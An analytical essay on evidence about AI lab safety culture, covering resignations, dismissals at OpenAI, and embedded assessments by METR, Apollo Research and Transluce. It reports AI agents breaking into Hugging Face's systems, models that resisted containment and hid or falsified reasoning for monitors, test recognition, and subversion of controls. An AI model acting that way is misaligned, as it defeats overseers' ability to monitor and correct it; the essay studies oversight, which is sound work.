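In 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into its research division, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web quotes a promise that the change would bring a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left that summer. Somebody who worked there before and after the merger could say whether working more closely with researchers helped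 safety staff to hear about problems earlier or made it harder for them to object.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who had been given months for GPT-4 now had days for newer models. One tester told the paper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation does speed up some tests, but it doesn't give people more time to think about strange results.

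### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the safety team's work on transparency, including the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). This work probably gave him an unusually close view of how OpenAI turned internal findings into published statements.

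Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI moved too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care. He blamed the company's "broken" culture rather than a missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". He pointed to an incident earlier in the year, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He wanted the industry to copy the layered safeguards used in aviation and nuclear power.

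OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay is good evidence that safety concerns can override the launch schedule, but it is compatible with most of what Robinson described, since one delay is weak evidence about the other launches.

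Robinson's view that the rules were not the main problem deserves some weight because he helped write them. It is hard to confirm that a culture is broken, but his claim that there was "too little room for care" could be checked against dates. For each of the 12 launches, OpenAI must know when staff finished testing, when the Safety Advisory Group received the reports and when leadership decided. If the group regularly received the reports only a day or two before an already scheduled launch, that would support his claim. If it usually had weeks, and sometimes used that time to postpone a launch, his claim would look weaker. Robinson could not publish the internal reports himself.

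His comparison with aviation supports only part of his argument. According to Downer, the aviation industry also learned by trial and error, but it changed its designs slowly enough for the lessons to stay relevant. The comparison is therefore a better reason to criticize the pace of OpenAI's launches than its habit of learning from failures.

Some readers doubted Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 quotes a demand that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The request is fair, but the answer would not settle much. Owning shares gives a person a financial reason to keep quiet. A person who has sold them can afford to speak, while a colleague who needs the salary may agree but say nothing.

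Robinson's charge was widely reported, but all the coverage comes from one witness. Bloomberg reported it in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and Robinson repeated it a week later to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to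 audit the incident independently.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee or advise the company, including the board's safety committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied telling The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

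Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and said elsewhere that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. Korbak and OpenAI therefore disagree even about what he was accused of. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose every technical secret. But he thought the kind of information involved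 mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had not specified it.

Both sides have reputations to protect. The three researchers were describing events only days old, so poor memory is not the main problem. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, so he probably could not check his messages afterward. OpenAI still has them but may have legitimate reasons not to publish them, such as other employees' privacy.

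Records could settle some of the dispute. METR should have copies of what Korbak sent, which an independent reviewer could compare with the rules on what he was allowed to share. A dated request to the IT department would support Wang's account. Neither record would show why OpenAI chose dismissal over a warning, or whether it would have treated someone outside the safety team the same way.

The dismissals may also affect what other employees are willing to say. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which they could know only from colleagues who were still talking to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very powerful AI. Two similar complaints, two years apart, are some evidence of a lasting problem, but both come from critics who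 had left. If they are right, a researcher who interviewed OpenAI's staff now would hear fewer doubts than the staff have.

### Ivan Vendrov's memories of early Anthropic

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the months from October 2022 to May 2023, about three and a half years after they ended. There were about forty people in Anthropic's office when Ivan Vendrov started work there in late 2022, and the company now has more than 5,000 employees. He calls his essay "the experience of one guy in a junior role". He wrote little down at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than their exact wording, and has changed some details to protect people's identities. He also favours emotional moments because he remembers them more clearly and can describe them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

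Vendrov had expected to help decide how Anthropic would use its models to benefit people, but found that others had already made most of those decisions. The company planned to automate customer support and similar work, and use the revenue to raise money for bigger models and more research. He also doubted that its approach to alignment would work for much more capable models.

Nobody seems to have told him to keep quiet. He found the leaders "very responsive to criticism" and his colleagues brilliant, but he kept losing the argument. He felt that the company was not doing what mattered. "I swallow my doubts," he writes of that November, having decided that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

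Vendrov says little about decisions to release a model. His essay is useful mainly because it describes a kind of doubt that draft reports and reviewers' comments would miss: an objection that a junior employee decides isn't good enough to write down. Roger Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger either, but he had sooty O-rings as physical evidence. Vendrov may also have been wrong, and losing an argument to well-informed colleagues is often a good reason to change one's mind.

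*Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), a second essay he published the same day, argues that the company seeks power while needing to be seen as good. He may have chosen memories that fit this view, so the ones that don't fit are more credible. For example, he recalls a co-founder complaining that a surprise visit from a sushi chef had set the wrong tone, and that rice and beans would have been better.

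Vendrov quotes a few lines from a journal he kept at the time. When his manager suggested working longer hours to make room for the projects he believed in, he wrote, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like". These entries are the closest thing to field notes in any of the accounts. He hopes former colleagues will add their own memories, and people who attended the same meetings could confirm or correct his.

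### Jacob Coxon and a colleague who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that the post announcing his departure received 159 million views. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

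Coxon had recent experience at both companies, which is unusual. He would have known how quickly they were training new models and what they prioritized. But most safety tests come after pretraining, so his job would have given him a less direct view of how staff interpreted the results. Much of his work was presumably confidential. In the quoted part of his post, he judges the companies but doesn't mention a particular decision that anyone could check. An interviewer could ask him which decision changed his mind, and then look for dated plans or messages about it.

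Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had written. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Hubinger still worked there, so his view can't be explained by the tendency of unhappy people to leave.

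Hubinger wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best", and he did not agree that it was behaving irresponsibly. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years. The warning is therefore poor evidence that something had recently gone wrong inside the company. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's August rating of "low", because that rating covered the company's existing models and Hubinger was talking about the next ten years.

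Other former employees have made a milder criticism. Nolan (2026) spoke to three of them and two other people familiar with the company for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and reports that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

### The unnamed sources in the Axios report

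On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the account closest to a decision still being made. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely.

According to these sources, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

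The debate was still going on, so hindsight matters less here than in Vendrov's essay. Anonymity let people speak without losing their jobs. But readers can't tell whether a source had tested one of these models or had only heard about the tests from a colleague, and some of the sources worked outside the companies. Even if 25 of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up no more than 0.5 per cent of its staff. They may have described their colleagues' opinions accurately, but there were too few of them to show that "many" employees shared those opinions.

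The phrase "models too powerful to ever release" in the page's headline was stronger than the article itself. The sources who thought the problems could be fixed had not said "ever". People who summarised Anthropic's staff survey had also stated its results more firmly, but in that case the change made the risk sound smaller.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company denied that employees had doubts.

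Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. He said the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (Wright, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*). In October Amodei had also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

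These delays are evidence that executives don't always choose profit. They don't show whether employees' objections influenced the decisions, and the information comes from the company itself. The containment test results would be better evidence about the models. An anonymous survey of everyone who had worked on those tests could show how many shared the doubts, but not whether the doubts were correct.

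### How testimony compares with field notes

Relying on accounts from people who left can give a badly distorted view of how many employees had doubts about safety. In a hypothetical team of 100, 20 people doubt that a model is safe. Ten of the doubters resign, and so do four of the other 80, for unrelated reasons. A journalist who interviews all 14 leavers will find that 71 per cent of them had doubts, compared with 20 per cent of the whole team.

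An ethnographer who arrives after the resignations will underestimate how common doubts were before them. Only 10 of the remaining 86 people, or about 12 per cent, have doubts. Someone who began fieldwork at OpenAI in November 2026 would have had to find Robinson, Korbak, Balesni and Wang elsewhere.

Field notes are more reliable than later accounts on what people said and when, and they are free of hindsight. Robinson wrote about OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed how he remembered earlier launches. But people who leave sometimes notice things they had stopped seeing at work. If a team has gone through the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, its current members may sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

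Employees usually have far more experience than a visitor. Robinson's 12 launches took place over three and a half years, so an observer would have to stay that long to see as many. Korbak could also judge whether a method for monitoring a model was likely to work, which few ethnographers could do.

Ethnographers and former employees would both normally have to keep the company's secrets. Before fieldwork starts, an ethnographer can try to negotiate what they may publish. A former employee has usually signed the company's own agreement and must decide later, often alone, how much it allows. Vendrov responded to this constraint by writing about the sushi, the massages and his sleepless nights, so his readers learn much more about how it felt to work at Anthropic than about how the company judged its models.

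## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors can negotiate confidentiality terms before they start, whereas former employees have to decide afterwards how much their agreements let them say. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let several assessors work on site with some of the models, records and tools that staff use. The assessors are mostly AI researchers who come to check claims about models, not to study the people who make them. Even so, their visits are probably the closest thing so far to independent fieldwork in a frontier lab.

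### A pilot with four companies

METR began with a pilot, assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the company was progressing.

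METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose, but the public report did not need their approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had more independence than in some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started it and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings would make the industry look safer than it was.

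METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies also removed several "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where these had been. Losing such details may make little difference to a risk estimate, but an ethnographer might have needed them more, for example if one was a remark explaining why staff trusted a particular safeguard.

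METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". This is a sensible test, but METR doesn't mention applying it to flattering claims. If it applied the test only to criticism, its report would favour the companies even if every sentence was true.

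Gusterson came to like the weapons designers he studied, which may have softened his account of them. METR had a more practical difficulty, because it hoped to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and would need the companies' cooperation again. A commenter on the online summary thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but by the autumn, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, the companies had more reason to want an outsider's opinion.

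### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). In the spring, it had a veto over METR's review of its February risk report but did not use it.

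EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It hopes they will come to understand its systems about as well as it does.

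The arrangement is reasonable, since otherwise nobody outside the company might see the material at all. But the company whose claims METR is checking also decides which evidence METR may print. A company can have a commercial reason for removing a figure that is also embarrassing, and an outsider would struggle to tell which reason mattered more.

Anthropic also expects evaluators to know how tests can go wrong and to own no shares in the company. It is working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability would be a problem for an ethnographer because a meeting can't be rerun, but a second ethnographer could look for the same pattern in later meetings, much as Havstad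 looked for Latour and Woolgar's findings in another laboratory.

### Eleven weeks on the speed of research

METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic on 5 November, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had addressed this question in its own risk reports, with a staff survey in February and a contested claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" in August.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person, and held about 15 interviews. Havstad conducted 21 interviews in a single biology laboratory, and Latour stayed at the Salk Institute for almost two years. But METR had a narrower question than either of them, and much of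 its evidence was numerical.

That evidence included data on each main stage of training, scores for unreleased models, headcount, forecasts for a future model, staff surveys, and the Slack polls on productivity. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The work was also already nine weeks old when Anthropic announced "employee-like access", so the November findings are not a full trial of the October terms.

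METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the study shared the central judgement, which implies that some did not. An observer inside METR's team might have learned what the others thought and why their views did not prevail.

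The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimate of 1.9 came from Anthropic's models alone, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make part of the acceleration an artifact of measurement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

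METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic were working at twice its old pace, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

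Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so at least it had not set out to confirm the result.

### The evidence METR could not print

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers when information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

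Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious bottleneck, but they can't examine the analysis behind that conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Even a reader who trusted METR to report the figures honestly might have interpreted them differently.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of reliance in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra wrote that outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, companies can copy one another's safety methods, scientists who don't stand to profit from faster development can join the argument, and the public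 can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one.

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. METR, for example, did not release its prompts or code after investigating the Hugging Face incident. But the November study falls well short of her standard, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR had two poor options, which were to publish a conclusion with much of the support missing or to keep to weaker evidence that everyone could see. It chose the first and labelled the gaps, which is more useful than publishing nothing.

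The contrast with METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests that deeper access does not necessarily lead to a fuller public account. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review of the February risk report, which relied on a small amount of private material. In the autumn METR saw far more of the important material but could publish less of it. Unlike Gusterson, who had to work without secret evidence at Livermore, METR read confidential evidence but had to leave it out of its published account.

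METR also disclosed that Anthropic had planned to let it check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It could afford to refuse, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its list of updates. METR still depends on companies for access, however, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect whether they let it in again.

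A reader would learn more about Anthropic's priorities from the reason for dropping the computing check than from most published policies. Somebody may have decided that the figures were too sensitive or would take too long to prepare. METR's short account shows that the decision was made during the study, but an ethnographer would have tried to find out who made it and what they said to colleagues at the time.

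### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, each may get access to model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data or monitoring systems, or may talk with the staff responsible.

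METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that Goodfire declined to be bought by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but an assessor whose findings go mainly to the company does little to help outsiders check a claim.

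Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

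OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing but not for the staff's time. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. It will give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee. The second restriction covers the models the public knows least about, and the employees who spoke to Axios in November were worried about unreleased models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests failed on such a model, the board will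 know, but readers will see only Transluce's assessment of released models.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research has the clearest list of things to find out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that developers use to align or control it or its successors. OpenAI and Apollo have framed the work as a test of four claims:

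1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, somebody could detect it.

To test the first claim, Apollo will look at checkpoints and records of how OpenAI changed the training, as well as the finished models. Testing the second claim runs into the experimenter's regress that Collins described, because a test that brings out no subversion may be too weak.

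The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and found no attempt at subversion. It could then be 95 per cent confident that attempts occurred in fewer than about one transcript in 1,000. If its method recognised only half of the attempts, the limit would rise to one in 500, so a million transcripts could contain up to 2,000 attempts. The true limit might be much higher if the model hid its reasoning well.

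Writing the claims down before the work begins makes it hard for Apollo to replace a claim with a milder one if the evidence turns out badly, and an ethnographer could compare the final wording with the original list. But the list can also narrow the investigation. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that investigators should spend their time generating hypotheses and new evidence. Apollo may notice something important about how OpenAI decides that a test is good enough, but no claim on its list directly covers that.

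Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on the training against deception that made models mention tests more often. This experience should help Apollo find weaknesses, but Apollo may also be assessing methods it helped develop.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls these rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the agreement.

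### When a conversation counts as evidence

One of Apollo's conditions would be particularly difficult for an ethnographer. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to its statement quoted by Mowshowitz.

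An assessor has good reason to check what people say, because an engineer may misremember a test result or guess about another team's system, and it would be unfair to publish the mistake as a fact about OpenAI. Records are better evidence than somebody's memory of a conversation for questions such as whether a monitor covered every training run.

But an ethnographer often wants to report what people said, whether or not it was correct. Suppose a tester tells an assessor that she stopped trying to make a model misbehave after two days because the launch date was already fixed. Test logs could confirm the two days and a calendar could confirm the date, but neither would show that the date was why she stopped. OpenAI might sincerely attest to a different reason, such as a manager's view that the tests had been thorough enough. The published account could then describe the tests and the launch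 date but omit the doubt her explanation raised about whether the testing was thorough enough.

The same rule would have removed much of the evidence in earlier studies. Nobody outside Thiokol heard Jerry Mason tell Robert Lund to take off his engineering hat on the night before the Challenger launch. A researcher working under Apollo's terms who learned of the remark from Roger Boisjoly would have needed confirmation from Thiokol or independent proof. Thiokol's written recommendation to launch would easily have met the rule. Several matching accounts from people in the room might count as proof, but an assessor would have to settle that with the company beforehand.

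Latour's records of shop talk would be even harder to verify. He reconstructed K and John's argument about melatonin from his notes, and without him nobody could have established exactly what they said. The laboratory's data could show whether melatonin affected the test, but not that John's comment first opened K's assumption to question.

Attestation could also expose the speaker. Ethnographers usually protect the people they study by changing names and details, but an assessor who asks OpenAI to confirm a remark has to describe it to the company. In a team of five, a manager could probably guess who made it. OpenAI's safety staff may be especially cautious after the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, which he, but not OpenAI, links to his contact with METR.

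A second rule makes confidential conversations even harder. OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees Apollo can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee with a serious doubt might not be on the list, and the people who chose the names couldn't have known about doubts that employees had never mentioned.

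Apollo's right to report a refusal is some protection. If Apollo disclosed that OpenAI had declined to attest to eight of ten statements, readers would learn something about the company even without knowing what the statements were. They would learn much less from one refusal, because the employee might have been wrong.

### What critics and companies want

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what an assessor has missed. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. Slack access would be at least as important to an ethnographer, because messages written before a decision can't have been adjusted to fit its outcome,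 and they often show the order in which people changed their minds.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but thinks they break Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its terms of access were not comparable to an employee's. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because six people reading the raw reasoning of an unreleased model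 have deep access to that model, even if they can't ask the employees sitting near them what they think of it.

The main arrangements give assessors quite different combinations of time, access and freedom to publish.

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | METR staff | One month | Best internal models, raw reasoning and unpublished information | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but not block the report |
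| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Equal to 2.5 full-time staff | 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose this |
| METR at Anthropic under the October terms | Six | From October 2026 | Internal tools, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and staff conversations need attestation or independent proof |
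| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

### How much access would be enough

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone decides to sell it. It may also recognise that it is being tested, and evaluators who see only its answers are unlikely to notice this.

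The next level is access to earlier checkpoints, raw reasoning and the model's internal workings, known as white-box access. This helps an evaluator tell a model that behaves well from one that has recognised the test. But it doesn't reveal the company's own practices, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff react to worrying behaviour. Apollo Research points out that these can matter just as much. In 2026, METR staff tested how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal AI agents and found new weaknesses at both companies.

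An assessor examining procedures needs access to the company's records and some of its staff, which is roughly what OpenAI has agreed to in selected areas. Apollo went further in September, arguing for "employee-equivalent access", but accepted less than that in November. The phrase needs a definition because access varies among employees. An accountant and a safety researcher can open very different files, and neither can read the chief executive's email. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment team is more useful because it specifies which employees' access METR is supposed to match.

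An ethnographer would want most of the same access, but would care less about running their own tests on a checkpoint than about sitting in when staff discussed the results. They would also need permission to describe a disagreement without naming the people involved, and none of the published terms clearly provides it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluators, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Transluce will use them to document how it worked at OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week visit with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalised the details. By then Transluce should have published its list of the requests that OpenAI approved and refused. That list will be better evidence of how much an assessor can see than either side's description of the agreement.

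## How to study one alignment claim from inside a company

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as questions arise. An ethnographer who wanted to attend meetings for months would have to explain much more at the start, and following a single claim would help. A good candidate is the claim that a new model shows no sign of hidden goals, meaning aims it pursues while concealing them from its developers. The design below is a proposal built from methods researchers have used elsewhere.

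### Choosing the claim before the result

A researcher who picks a claim after a disaster already knows the outcome, as Vaughan did with Challenger. Choosing earlier avoids this, but the observer can't yet know what the company will say. System cards make the choice easier because companies return to the same subjects. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued for "Lack of Consistent Dangerous Goals" as a separate claim. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" or of long-term strategic deception. The next card will probably contain a sentence on the same subject, so the observer can commit in advance to following how staff write that sentence, whatever it says, or how they decide to leave it out.

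The observer should also commit to a particular release, such as the first major model after an agreed date, so that the company can't pick a model it expects to do well. Before the first test, the observer would give someone outside the company a dated copy of the plan, including the patterns that would count as good or bad reasoning.

In the Mythos 5.1 sentence, "did not find" is a narrower claim than "there were none", and how much narrower depends on what the monitors covered and could recognise. Elsewhere in the same summary, Anthropic reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and completing secret side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. An observer would want to know who at Anthropic connected the two findings, and whether anyone suggested presenting them together.

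### People, meetings and papers

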